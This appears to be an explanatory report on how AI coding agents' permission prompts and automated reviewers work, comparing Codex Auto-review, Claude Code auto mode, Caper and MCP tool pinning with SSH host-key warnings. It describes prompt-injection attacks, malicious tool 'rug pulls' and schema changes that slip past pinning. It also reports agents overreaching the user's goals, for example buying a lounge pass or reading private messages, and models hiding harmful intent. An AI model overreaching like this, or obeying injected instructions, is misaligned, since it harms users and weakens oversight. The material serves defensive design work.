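OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. When Codex asks to act outside its sandbox, a separate agent decides whether to approve the request in the user's place. It considers the likely damage and the user's intentions, and it can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

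Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied seven.
- After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

In manual mode, all 720 would have interrupted someone. The proportions vary with the work and the sandbox settings.

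Auto-review's approval rate of about 99% shows that it rarely gets in the way, but not whether it approves the right actions, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. In separate synthetic tests, it denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The denial rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when the researchers included attacks that deleted or altered data. Auto-review allowed some of these attacks mostly because it rated them as not serious enough, and the researchers often agreed, so some of its apparent errors are disagreements about severity.

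Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to compare the two products in July 2026, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each model it tested. The attempts succeeded 19.03% of the time against an OpenAI model with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without it, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode adds. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

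The sandbox boundary is a simple and predictable trigger, but it depends on where an action reaches rather than how much harm it does. An agent could ruin a week of work in its own folder without triggering Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox or make a harmful request look innocent.

### Letting users write rules about consequences

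Users can also set standing rules for kinds of consequence, such as spending or deletion, that apply whichever tool the agent uses. In August 2026, Ting Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry in the main experiment of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

Everyone supervised the same simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's stated goals, and the other seven went beyond those goals, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action individually. A second group decided only the ten actions that a reviewing model referred to them, which included all seven that went beyond the user's goals. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending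 or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approving every action | Automated review | Consequence rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, people with consequence rules blocked less overreach than people who approved every action, by 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with automated review was 14.5 points, but it wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

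Participants decided very little in advance when setting the rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It isn't clear why these participants approved more. Those who chose "never" didn't see prompts for that category, so the people who did see them may have been more permissive. That can't explain the 20-point gap, because the gap also counts actions that "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people felt safer after setting rules, but the study didn't test this. Nineteen of the 35 joined the group after random assignment had ended, but when Yan excluded late recruits, the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points.

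The broad categories were part of the problem. The airport ride the user had requested and the lounge pass they hadn't requested both counted as spending money, so neither "allow" nor "never" was right for both. But the breadth of the categories doesn't explain the choices about private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything useful, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

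A supporter of the consequence view could object that Yan measured departures from the task, not harm. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which probably wasn't worth blocking, and all 31 people who saw the prompt under an "ask" rule approved it. Reading private messages is harder to dismiss as harmless, but 17 of 23 people approved that too. The simulation involved no real money or messages, which may have made people less careful.

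The consequence rules reduced the number of prompts, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the agent proceeds unless the user has canceled. This would interrupt people less than a prompt would.

### Showing the reviewer what a command did

A reviewer can judge only the consequences it knows about, and the text of a command such as `npm run build` may not reveal them. One remedy is to predict the effects from the command and the files it refers to. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead run the command first and then decide whether to keep its results.

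Their system, Caper, handles each shell command in five steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the sandbox.
2. It runs the command there without network access and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It condenses what happened into a report of at most 8 kilobytes. The report lists changed files, attempted connections, output, and any reading of passwords or other protected data.
4. A reviewing model compares the report with the user's task and the conversation so far.
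5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The evaluation of Caper used 102 tasks in which a requested command secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command, but the command ran a harmless program. The table shows how the same reviewing model performed when given different information.

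| Information given to the reviewing model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Predicted effects added | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Observed effects added | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without any approval, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Predictions reduced harm about as well as observations did, with a difference of only four tasks. But predictions left the model uncertain, and it blocked 63 of the 102 safe twins, compared with one when it had observed effects. This is consistent with the earlier proof, because the report gives the reviewer information that differs between two identical commands.

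Wu and colleagues also tested Caper inside Claude Code, where using it in place of auto mode's own reviewer cut harmful outcomes on these tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%. Both versions used the same OpenAI model for review, so the result shows the value of the report but doesn't show how auto mode performs with its usual Anthropic model. On a broader set of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% with auto mode, the best of the six existing systems tested.

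When the reviewing model received only the command and its observed effects, without the user's request, one dangerous task in 102 ended in harm and the model blocked none of the safe twins. This result is limited support for judging consequences alone, because every dangerous program in the test destroyed a file it had no reason to touch. The user's request matters more when the same effect could be welcome or unwanted, as with deleting old branches.

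The timing of the report also matters. YoloFS, an earlier system, shows the agent a summary of the changes after each command and leaves the agent to undo any damage. With YoloFS, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The agent never reversed anything in 36 of the 102 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm.

Caper adds about half a second to each command it allows, not counting the reviewing model's time. Its main limitation is that a snapshot can restore files but can't recall data that has left the sandbox. Caper therefore blocks network access during the trial and reports only that the command tried to connect. The trial also covers just one run, so a program could behave well during it and cause harm later. The researchers didn't test attackers who adapt to the system in this way.

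### Judging the auditor's email by its possible harm

A test based only on consequences doesn't use past approvals, so it needs no record of them. It can work from the user's first action, and it can't extend an old approval to something new. For the same reason, if the original email was serious enough to need approval, call A and every other identical copy need it too.

The table compares three rules for the auditor's email. The first requires approval before any company document leaves the firm. The second requires it only before personal or client data leaves. The third adds a check on whether the user requested the email.

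| Later call | Any company document | Personal or client data only | Personal or client data, or not requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: identical call, same task | Asks | Runs | Runs |
| B: same recipient, summary_v2.pdf | Asks | Runs if the file is an ordinary summary | Also depends on whether the request covers new versions |
| C: outside address, payroll.xlsx | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| D: identical call, but the file now holds client records | Asks | Asks if the host checks the contents | Asks if the host checks the contents |
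| E: identical call, unrelated task, prompted by a web page | Asks | Runs | Asks if the host can tell that the user didn't request it |

The first rule catches every dangerous call, but its prompts for A, D and E could look identical. A user who has approved A several times might approve D without opening the file. The second rule produces fewer prompts but depends on knowing what is in the attachment. Caper's method doesn't help much here, because the host can't send an email as a trial and then take it back, so it would have to inspect the file before sending it.

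The third rule can separate E from A, but only on the basis of what the user has authorised. A reviewing model could make the mistake Anthropic found and treat the original approval as consent to the later email.

Reviewing E gives the host a chance to discover, before the agent's next action, that a web page is steering the agent. A host that considers only consequences might let the call through and miss this chance, because a second copy of the summary does the auditor no harm.

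## What SSH's trust on first use shows about first approvals and change warnings

Any rule that reuses an approval depends on a sound first decision and on noticing when something has changed. SSH (Secure Shell), a protocol for logging in to remote machines, has depended on both since the 1990s. In its usual method, trust on first use, the user accepts a machine's identity at first contact, and SSH remembers it and warns the user only if it changes. Years of experience with SSH show how people respond to first requests and later warnings.

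### How SSH recognises a server

An SSH server identifies itself with a host key, which has a public half and a private half. ("Host" here means the server, not the application an agent runs in.) The key protects against a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone on the network poses as the server to the user and as the user to the server, and can then read or alter everything that passes between them.

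A typical client checks the key as follows:

1. The server sends its public key and signs data from the session to prove that it holds the private half.
2. The client looks up the server's name in a stored list. In OpenSSH, a common version of the software, this is a file called `known_hosts`.
3. If the name isn't there, the client shows the key's fingerprint, a short code computed from the key, and asks whether to connect. The manual page SSH Tectia's *Server Authentication with Public Keys* advises users to check the fingerprint with the server's administrator, preferably by telephone.
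4. If the user agrees, the client stores the key.
5. On later visits, the client connects without asking if the server's key matches the stored one.
6. If the keys differ, the client shows a warning and stops. The user then has to delete the stored key before connecting, according to Red Hat's *Event Sequence of an SSH Connection*.

This is exact matching applied to the server's identity. The client doesn't compare the commands that the user runs after logging in.

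### Why the designers accepted a weak first step

*The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) describes two ways for a client to check that a server's key is the right one. The client can keep its own list of servers' keys, which needs no central organisation but can become hard to maintain. Alternatively, it can store only the key of a certification authority, an organisation that vouches for servers' keys by signing them.

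No widely used system existed for certifying SSH servers' keys, so the protocol lets a client accept an unchecked key at first contact. Ylonen and Lonvick advise against allowing this by default, but they defend the option because people gain nothing from a security tool they don't use, and older login tools such as telnet offered much less protection. Even with an unchecked key, SSH protects against anyone who only listens to the traffic.

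Trust on first use assumes that no attacker is present at first contact, that each key continues to identify the same server, and that keys change rarely enough for a warning to deserve attention. If an attacker intercepted one connection in 100,000 and an administrator had legitimately changed the key for one in 50, only about one warning in 2,000 would indicate an attack. If legitimate changes instead affected one connection in 100,000, half of the warnings would indicate an attack.

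### A warning that worked, up to a point

SSH's defenders argue that users know a lot about the machines they log in to, including when a key should change. An attacker has to be present at the first connection or cause a key change that the user can see. The Financial Cryptography blog post *Say it ain't so?* (2008) makes this case with an example.

The blogger connected to a server that colleagues were rebuilding and saw an unfamiliar key. He asked the administrator, who hadn't changed it. He accepted the key anyway because he needed to get in, but became more suspicious when the server asked for a password, which it didn't normally require. He had a colleague change his password before he logged in. They then found that an intruder had replaced the server's SSH software with a version that recorded passwords.

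The blogger credits SSH with alerting people to the problem. But a commenter pointed out that in a real man-in-the-middle attack, accepting the key would have been enough to hand over the session to the attacker. The intruder also recorded other administrators' real passwords. The blogger wrote in the comments that several people had to work together to discover the problem.

The message he saw was also milder than the usual warning about a changed key. The client had stored one type of key and the server offered another, so the client treated the new one as unknown. *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?* (Gutmann, 2011) describes an attack tool that exploits a similar gap by making the client use a different version of the protocol, which has its own key. The user then sees the routine question for a new server.

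A malicious tool provider could similarly remove an approved tool and offer a replacement under another name. The host might then show the agent's user an ordinary first-approval prompt instead of a change warning.

### What people do with fingerprints

Gutmann wanted to test whether people would notice a false fingerprint that closely resembled the real one. He asked IT support staff at two large organisations, with several thousand computer-literate users between them, how many users in the past several years had called or emailed to verify a server's key when it changed. The staff couldn't remember a single case or find any record of one. Gutmann dropped the experiment, because a close imitation couldn't produce fewer checks than a completely different key.

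This inquiry asked support staff and didn't observe users directly. Gutmann doesn't report how many keys changed or how many people saw a warning, and the inquiry would have missed anyone who asked a colleague or gave up on the connection. But if careful checking had been common, at least one user should have called over several years of key changes.

Ylonen, who invented SSH, writes in *SSH Key Management Challenges and Requirements* (2019) that users in large organisations generally accept unknown keys and don't understand warnings about changed ones. He bases this on Gutmann's result and his own experience, so it isn't an independent measurement.

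Ylonen writes that in an organisation with 100,000 servers, administrators may reinstall 2,000 (2%) every day, usually giving each a new key. If the reinstallations are spread at random, a user who returns to a server after 30 days has a 45% chance of finding that its key has changed (1 − 0.98³⁰). He thinks trust on first use works well in small, stable environments with skilled users but offers little security in large ones that change constantly.

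Keys on the wider internet appear to be more stable. *Active and Passive Collection of SSH key material for cyber threat intelligence* (2022), which describes an internet-wide record of these keys, notes that administrators renew them less often than keys for secure websites. So a key-change warning can be informative for someone with one rented server but nearly meaningless for an employee of a large bank.

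A key also doesn't always identify one machine. Ylonen found a technically skilled organisation where 30,000 servers shared the same key. Anyone who took over one of them could have posed as any of the others without triggering a warning.

### GitHub's replacement key

In March 2023, GitHub, which stores code for software developers, discovered that the private half of one of its host keys had briefly appeared in a public folder. It replaced the key on 24 March as a precaution and said it had no reason to believe that anyone had abused it (*We updated our RSA SSH host key*, 2023).

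People whose computers had stored GitHub's old key saw a warning in capital letters that someone could be eavesdropping on them, followed by a note that the key might simply have changed. GitHub published the new fingerprint and a command for deleting the old key. It also published a command that downloaded the new keys from its website and relied on the website's certificate to show that they were genuine.

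SSH's warning came at the wrong time. While the old key was exposed, anyone who had copied it could have posed as GitHub, and users' computers would have accepted it without a warning because it matched the key they had saved. The warnings began when GitHub replaced the key, which removed the danger.

Some people did check. On a Perl developers' mailing list, Dave Mitchell asked whether GitHub had changed its key or he was seeing a real attack. Mottram (2023) replied in *Re: github changed ssh key?* with a link to GitHub's announcement. Gutmann's method would have missed this check because Mitchell asked other developers instead of a support desk.

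Automated systems had no one to ask whether to accept GitHub's new SSH key. In the EPICS Tech-talk mailing-list thread *GitHub's new rsa ssh host-key* (2023), one person reported that a system that builds and tests software had sent more than 100 emails about failed jobs. An agent running unattended would also have to choose between stopping work and accepting a change that nobody had reviewed.

### Browser warnings and what makes people heed them

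Web browsers provide much more data on how people respond to warnings. A browser warns the user when it can't verify a website's certificate, which may mean an attack but often means the site's owner made a mistake.

In the 2009 study *Crying Wolf*, by Sunshine and colleagues, 100 people were shown certificate warnings in a laboratory. When they tried to reach their bank, 90% continued past the warning in Firefox 2 and in Internet Explorer 7, and 55% did so in Firefox 3. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports these figures and describes a later replication, in which more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue, either because they felt safe or because they wanted to finish the task.

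Akhawe and Felt instead recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox during ordinary browsing in mid-2013.

| Warning | Continued in Firefox | Continued in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (a site that imitates another to steal information) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded the warnings about malicious software and phishing, which were almost always correct. They more often ignored certificate warnings, many of which were false alarms. This fits the idea that people are more likely to heed warnings that are usually right, but the warnings also differed in appearance and in the danger they described, so the comparison doesn't prove it.

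Several things could explain why people continued past certificate warnings more often in Chrome than in Firefox. One is that Firefox by default remembered an exception and didn't warn again about the same certificate on that site, while Chrome warned every time. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one suspect site but visits another nine times. Firefox would record one continuation out of two warnings, or 50%, and Chrome would record nine out of ten, or 90%, for the same behavior. A lower rate may therefore reflect fewer repeated warnings rather than greater caution.

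In Chrome, people continued past 81.8% of warnings about an unknown certificate issuer but only 57.4% of warnings about an expired certificate. Akhawe and Felt suggest that an expired certificate surprises people because the site used to work normally, whereas a site with an unknown issuer triggers the warning every time. If so, a real change can attract attention, as long as the user isn't used to seeing warnings on that site.

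Technical skill didn't reliably make people more careful. In Firefox, Linux users continued past 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. People who use SSH or run coding agents are also often technically skilled, so designers shouldn't assume that expertise will make up for a poor warning.

### From a server's identity to a tool's definition

A stored SSH key helps a client recognise the other party but doesn't show what that party will do. A host could apply trust on first use to the auditor's email by remembering the recipient's address and asking for approval only when an address is new. The host would then stop calls C and F, which go to an outside address, but let D run because the auditor is still the recipient, even though the file now contains client records.

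Tools present a similar problem because an MCP server can keep its name and address while changing what its tools do. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) calls this a rug pull when a provider does it maliciously after the user has approved a tool. In the paper's example, a wallpaper tool later starts searching the user's documents for financial information and uploading what it finds.

One defence is to pin the tool's definition, which means storing the approved version and asking again if it changes. The definition normally includes the tool's name, a description for the model, and an input schema that lists the arguments the tool accepts. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes a program that sits between the host and an MCP server and does this:

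1. When the user adds a server, the program blocks all its tools and keeps their descriptions from the model.
2. The user reads the server's instructions and its tools' definitions, then decides whether to trust them.
3. If the user agrees, the program stores the approved version and makes the tools available.
4. If a tool is new or its definition has changed, the program blocks that tool until the user reviews it. If the server's general instructions have changed, the program blocks the whole server.

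The program withholds descriptions because hostile text in them can steer a model before it calls any tool. Its first approval gives the user more information than SSH's does, since users can read a description but not a fingerprint. Reading a description properly takes longer, though, and Trail of Bits warns that people will stop paying attention if a server changes often.

Products differ in which parts of a tool's definition they pin. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) describes a scanner that detected changes in tools' descriptions. Vercel's *ai@7.0.19*, a release of its software for building AI applications, can also detect changes to a tool's title and input schema, but leaves the response to the application. FastMCP, another software framework for developers, doesn't define a standard fingerprint for tools because the parts of the definition that matter vary by application.

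### How often a pinned tool would need approval

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) measured how often real tool definitions changed across 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers from January 2025 to September 2026. It also counted how many new approvals four rules would have required for existing tools.

| When the host asks again | New approvals |
|---|---|
| Any part of the definition changes | 2,004 |
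| The input schema changes | 1,197 |
| The new schema may allow something the old one didn't | 645 |
| The new schema may reject calls that used to work | 617 |

Pinning the whole definition would have produced 109 requests across 337 updates of official servers, or about one for every three updates. For popular third-party servers, the total would have been 1,895 requests across 228 updates, or about eight per update. A host could group each update's requests into one prompt, but the user would still have several changes to read. These rates may not apply to other servers, because the servers weren't chosen at random and Ameur and colleagues included at most 20 releases of each.

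The rule with 645 requests is their own proposal, and it applies containment to the tool's definition. Let *S* be the approved schema and *S*′ the new one. Let *K* be the arguments that could affect an action's target, destination, account or method of execution. If *V*(*S*) is the set of combinations of values that *S* allows for those arguments, the approval survives when

*V*(*S*′) ⊆ *V*(*S*).

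The rule treats every argument as part of *K* by default, so it doesn't depend on anyone labelling the arguments correctly. It also requires asking for approval when the answer can't be determined.

Desktop Commander, a server that lets agents control a computer, has a tool for running commands. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` argument that lets the agent choose which program interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so the update would have passed a compatibility check. But a user who had approved commands for one interpreter hadn't approved them for all the others. The containment rule requires fresh approval here because the old schema didn't allow any value for `shell`.

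If an update only removes options, the containment rule keeps the approval and the user sees no prompt. Browsers treat extensions similarly, disabling one when an update adds a permission.

Of the 580 schema changes that kept every old call valid, 412 expanded what at least one argument could do. Many of these were probably harmless, such as a new option for sorting results. Three researchers who reviewed the arguments found at least 76 changes that affected something important, such as where data goes. The changes were concentrated in a few servers.

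The containment rule produces fewer prompts, but it ignores changes to descriptions, which Trail of Bits wants users to review for hostile text. Someone using all 39 servers would still get about 31 requests a month (645 over 21 months). Ameur and colleagues didn't test how many of those requests users would consider unnecessary.

They also examined eight products and found none that prompts for new approval specifically when an approved tool's schema expands, although they couldn't determine how two of them behave. According to its documentation, Claude Code matches its rules to tool names, so an approval would still apply after such a change.

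No rule based on definitions can catch a change that leaves the definition unchanged. In a staged test, a server changed its behaviour but kept the same schema, and the attack succeeded under every rule, including full pinning. The email tool could likewise start sending a copy of each message to a stranger.

### Checking a change without asking the user

SSH's developers and researchers have proposed several ways to check a key without relying on the user, and certificates are the most established. An organisation runs a certification authority that signs each server's key, and clients accept any key with a valid signature. Reinstalling a server then causes no warning as long as the authority signs the new key. Ylonen reports that several financial institutions use this method successfully, but that others found the management tools too expensive. Someone also has to deliver the authority's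 key safely to every client, so the problem of first contact remains for that key.

Bhatt and colleagues propose the equivalent for tools. A provider signs each version of a definition, and the host checks the signature before showing the tool to the user. If the contents have changed but the version number hasn't, the host treats this as tampering. The signature check also prevents a stranger from copying a well-known tool's name and description and passing the copy off as genuine.

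A valid signature is less reassuring for a tool than for a server. SSH mainly guards against an outsider posing as a trusted server. With a tool, the provider itself may be dishonest or may add a feature the user doesn't want, and its signature on the new version will still be valid. Bhatt and colleagues therefore require the user to approve every new version.

Administrators can also publish an SSH server's fingerprint in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses, where software can look it up. In *Fix it*, Hennig, Neef and Mayer examined 26.5 million German subdomains and found published fingerprints for only 10,462 (0.04%). They could compare the fingerprint with a running server in 3,267 cases. Half of those fingerprints were unsafe to rely on, because 437 didn't match the server's key and another 1,201 were on domains without the security feature that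 stops an attacker from altering the entry. The researchers notified 518 domain owners about such problems, and 27% fixed them.

A tool provider could likewise publish a hash of each definition, and a host could accept an update if its hash matched the published one. A match would show that the user received the same version as everyone else. But the provider would have to keep the hashes current, since an outdated one would cause needless reviews, and SSH's record on this isn't encouraging.

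In *Perspectives*, Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig instead propose using independent observers, servers called notaries that connect to SSH servers from different parts of the internet and record the keys they receive. When a client receives an unfamiliar key, it requests records from several notaries. It accepts the key only if at least *q* of *n* notaries have observed it continuously for a period *d*.

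Suppose a client requires agreement from four of five notaries over two days. An attacker on a café's wireless network can show the client a false key, but the notaries are elsewhere and receive the real one, so the client rejects the false key. GitHub's replacement key would also have failed this test for its first two days. A shorter period would let the client accept legitimate changes sooner, but it would also help an attacker who briefly controls all the routes to a server. By 2019, Ylonen had not come across any organisation using the system.

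For agents, observers could record which definition each MCP server gives to different users. Ameur and colleagues note that a public log could expose a server that shows a harmless definition to some clients and a different one to others. A host could also hold back an update until other people had used it for a few days, but this would also delay security fixes.

Where servers change often, Trail of Bits recommends that an organisation's security engineers review the updates centrally. If 500 employees use the same server, one careful review could replace 500 prompts. The engineers could also run the new version and watch what it does, which an employee looking at an approval prompt is unlikely to do.

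## How repeated approvals come to cover riskier actions

A changed key or tool definition gives a host something to detect, but an approval can also come to cover riskier actions when no single step looks like a change. Approval laundering, in which an earlier approval comes to authorise an action the approver never judged, can happen in four ways. People pay less attention as prompts repeat, saved rules cover more than the actions that led to them, small differences add up over a series of actions, and approvals pass to later sessions and other agents.

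### Attention falls as prompts repeat

In August 2026, Anthropic described a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

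Testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also counted the commands that only the testers or only the model caught.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester had also reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, the combined catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

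Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the researchers chose the moment for the swap, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%, though auto mode's low false-positive rate in Anthropic's earlier test suggests that it wasn't doing that. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why auto mode was becoming the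 default.

Anthropic adds that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many of them click through by reflex. The approval rate is weak evidence of this, because most prompts concern harmless commands that an attentive user would also approve. Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, although rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to ask for changes. *Let the Agent Do It?* quotes an older Anthropic figure of 93% for prompt approvals, so refusals may have fallen from 7% to 3%, although the mix of prompts may also have changed.

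The tester study says more about whether a host should reuse an approval. When someone approves an action, the odds that it is dangerous should change by a factor of

P(approve | dangerous) / P(approve | harmless).

Suppose people approve 97% of harmless commands. Early in a session, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by 0.83/0.97, or about 0.86, which lowers them by 14%. After 50 prompts, the factor is 0.95/0.97, or about 0.98, which lowers them by only 2%. These figures are rough because they combine testers with ordinary users. Still, a standing rule that a user creates at the fiftieth prompt is hardly better supported than one the host made up.

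### Why people approve

*Let the Agent Do It?* gives some of the reasons, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approve requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another often approves without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

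People lose attention more with some requests than with others. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. They are therefore likely to be least careful with requests that look familiar. Call D, the email whose attachment now contains client records, could be approved carelessly because its prompt looks exactly like the one for the approved email.

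The respondents were volunteers from professional networks and social media, and they described their own behaviour. Almost half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with a 13.6% catch rate, though the two figures come from different groups and settings.

The researchers conclude that a host shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may come from fatigue or time pressure. Yan's experiment with consequence rules, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, also found that approvals often contradicted what participants had said they wanted. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they would want the assistant to handle some of the actions. In 56 cases, a participant had said "never" to an action that went beyond the task and later received a prompt for it. They approved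 it in 24 of those cases, and 17 of the 35 participants did so at least once. Fatigue probably isn't the whole explanation, because the study took about 11 minutes on average. Some participants may have changed their minds when they saw the action in context.

### Rules grow wider than the actions behind them

People who are tired of approval prompts can save an "allow" rule, and many save very broad ones. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for shell commands by June 2026. It says that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which can run almost any code.

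These two percentages could refer to all users or only to those with rules. In the first case, 48% of all users had a rule that allowed practically anything, and in the second, about 24% did (0.48 × 0.495). The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with checks turned off.

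These figures come from before auto mode became the default. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules without deleting them, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

A user can also widen a rule with a single answer. In Li and colleagues' pricing example, ConLeash offers to allow searches throughout the parent folder, so the user can at least see the scope they are choosing. Li and colleagues call it "consent erosion" when users grant permanent access or click "allow" out of habit and the agent's permissions gradually exceed what they intended.

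A host that merges approvals automatically can cause the same problem without offering the user a choice. Suppose the user has approved reading two files in a folder of 40. The narrowest folder-based rule that covers both applies to the whole folder, including 38 files the user never considered and any file someone adds later. If the files are in different folders, the narrowest label in Li and colleagues' scheme that covers both is the entire local machine.

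Merging can also combine the most permissive parts of separate approvals. Using the same four parts as before, let φ₁ = (*s*₁, *d*₁, *T*₁, *E*₁) and φ₂ = (*s*₂, *d*₂, *T*₂, *E*₂) be two approved limits. The narrowest single limit that contains both is

φ₁ ⊔ φ₂ = (*s*₁ ⊔ *s*₂, *d*₁ ⊔ *d*₂, *T*₁ ∪ *T*₂, *E*₁ ∪ *E*₂),

where *s*₁ ⊔ *s*₂ is the narrowest label that covers both sources, and likewise for destinations. Suppose the user lets the agent email a public brochure to a customer and, separately, send the payroll file to a server on the firm's own network. Both files are in the same folder.

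| | Source | Destination | Sensitivity | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brochure to a customer | One file | Public internet | Not sensitive | Write |
| Payroll to the firm's server | One file | Internal network | Sensitive | Write |
| Merged limit | The folder | Public internet | Not sensitive, sensitive | Write |

Merging the two approvals into one limit allows the agent to email the payroll file to a stranger. Both original approvals were sensible, and neither permitted this. Keeping them as separate rules avoids the problem but makes the list of rules longer.

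Generalising from a single decision carries a similar risk. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a platform for comparing permission designs and tested six assistants in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. One was the assistant that Yan cites, and its broader rules didn't always suit later cases. They also found that user input could significantly improve privacy and security, and that no design worked best in every context. The test shows that such rules can fail, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often real people would accept a bad one.

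Yan proposes a narrower generalisation. After several approved emails to one recipient, the host could suggest a rule for that recipient alone, which the user would have to confirm. Emails to new recipients would still need approval. Like trust on first use, this would stop calls C and F but let D through. The suggestion would still rely on repeated approvals, but the user would make a separate decision about the rule. Yan also suggests that interfaces show people examples of what an "ask" rule would send back to them. A host could do the same for "allow" rules, for instance by listing a few of the 38 unseen files.

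### Small steps add up

A host can also allow actions far from anything the user reviewed if it compares each new action with the last one that ran. Suppose the host measures the difference between two actions as a distance and lets an action run if it is within 1 of the previous one. The user reviews action *a*₀, and the agent then takes ten more actions, each 0.8 away from the one before and all in the same direction. All ten run without fresh approval, though the last is 8 away from *a*₀.

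| Action | Distance from the previous action | Distance from *a*₀ | Compared with the last allowed action | Compared only with reviewed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | 0.8 | 0.8 | Runs | Runs |
| *a*₂ | 0.8 | 1.6 | Runs | Asks |
| *a*₃ | 0.8 | 2.4 | Runs | Runs if the user approved *a*₂ |
| *a*₁₀ | 0.8 | 8.0 | Runs | Asks |

When the host compares each action with the last one allowed, every action passes, yet *a*₁₀ is 8 away from the only action a person has seen. In general, if the threshold is *t*, the triangle inequality guarantees only that

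*d*(*a*₀, *a*ₙ) ≤ *nt*.

This limit grows with every action, so it eventually stops being useful. If the host instead compares new actions only with those a person approved, every action that runs without a prompt is within *t* of an approved one.

The auditor's email shows how quickly this can happen. Under the word-count test with a threshold of 0.80, call F passed, sending the approved summary to an outside address. Call C, which sends the payroll file to the same address, scored 0.71 and led to a prompt. But if the host adds F to its list of approved calls, C differs from an approved call only in its attachment, so its score rises to 0.86 and it runs without a prompt. If the host compared new calls only with reviewed ones, it would stop C, but F would still run.

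Containment avoids this weakness, provided that only a user's decision can create or widen a limit. If one action lies within a second, and the second lies within an approved limit, then the first also lies within that limit, so remembering an action that ran automatically doesn't expand what the agent may do. Being "close enough" doesn't carry over like this, since *a*₀ is close to *a*₁ and *a*₁ is close to *a*₂, but *a*₀ isn't close to *a*₂.

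The stricter comparison prompts the user more often. If every step has length *s* in the same direction and the user approves each request, the host shows a prompt once every ⌊*t*/*s*⌋ + 1 actions, where ⌊*x*⌋ means *x* rounded down. That is every second action for steps of 0.8, or five prompts in the ten-step example, and every sixth action for steps of 0.2.

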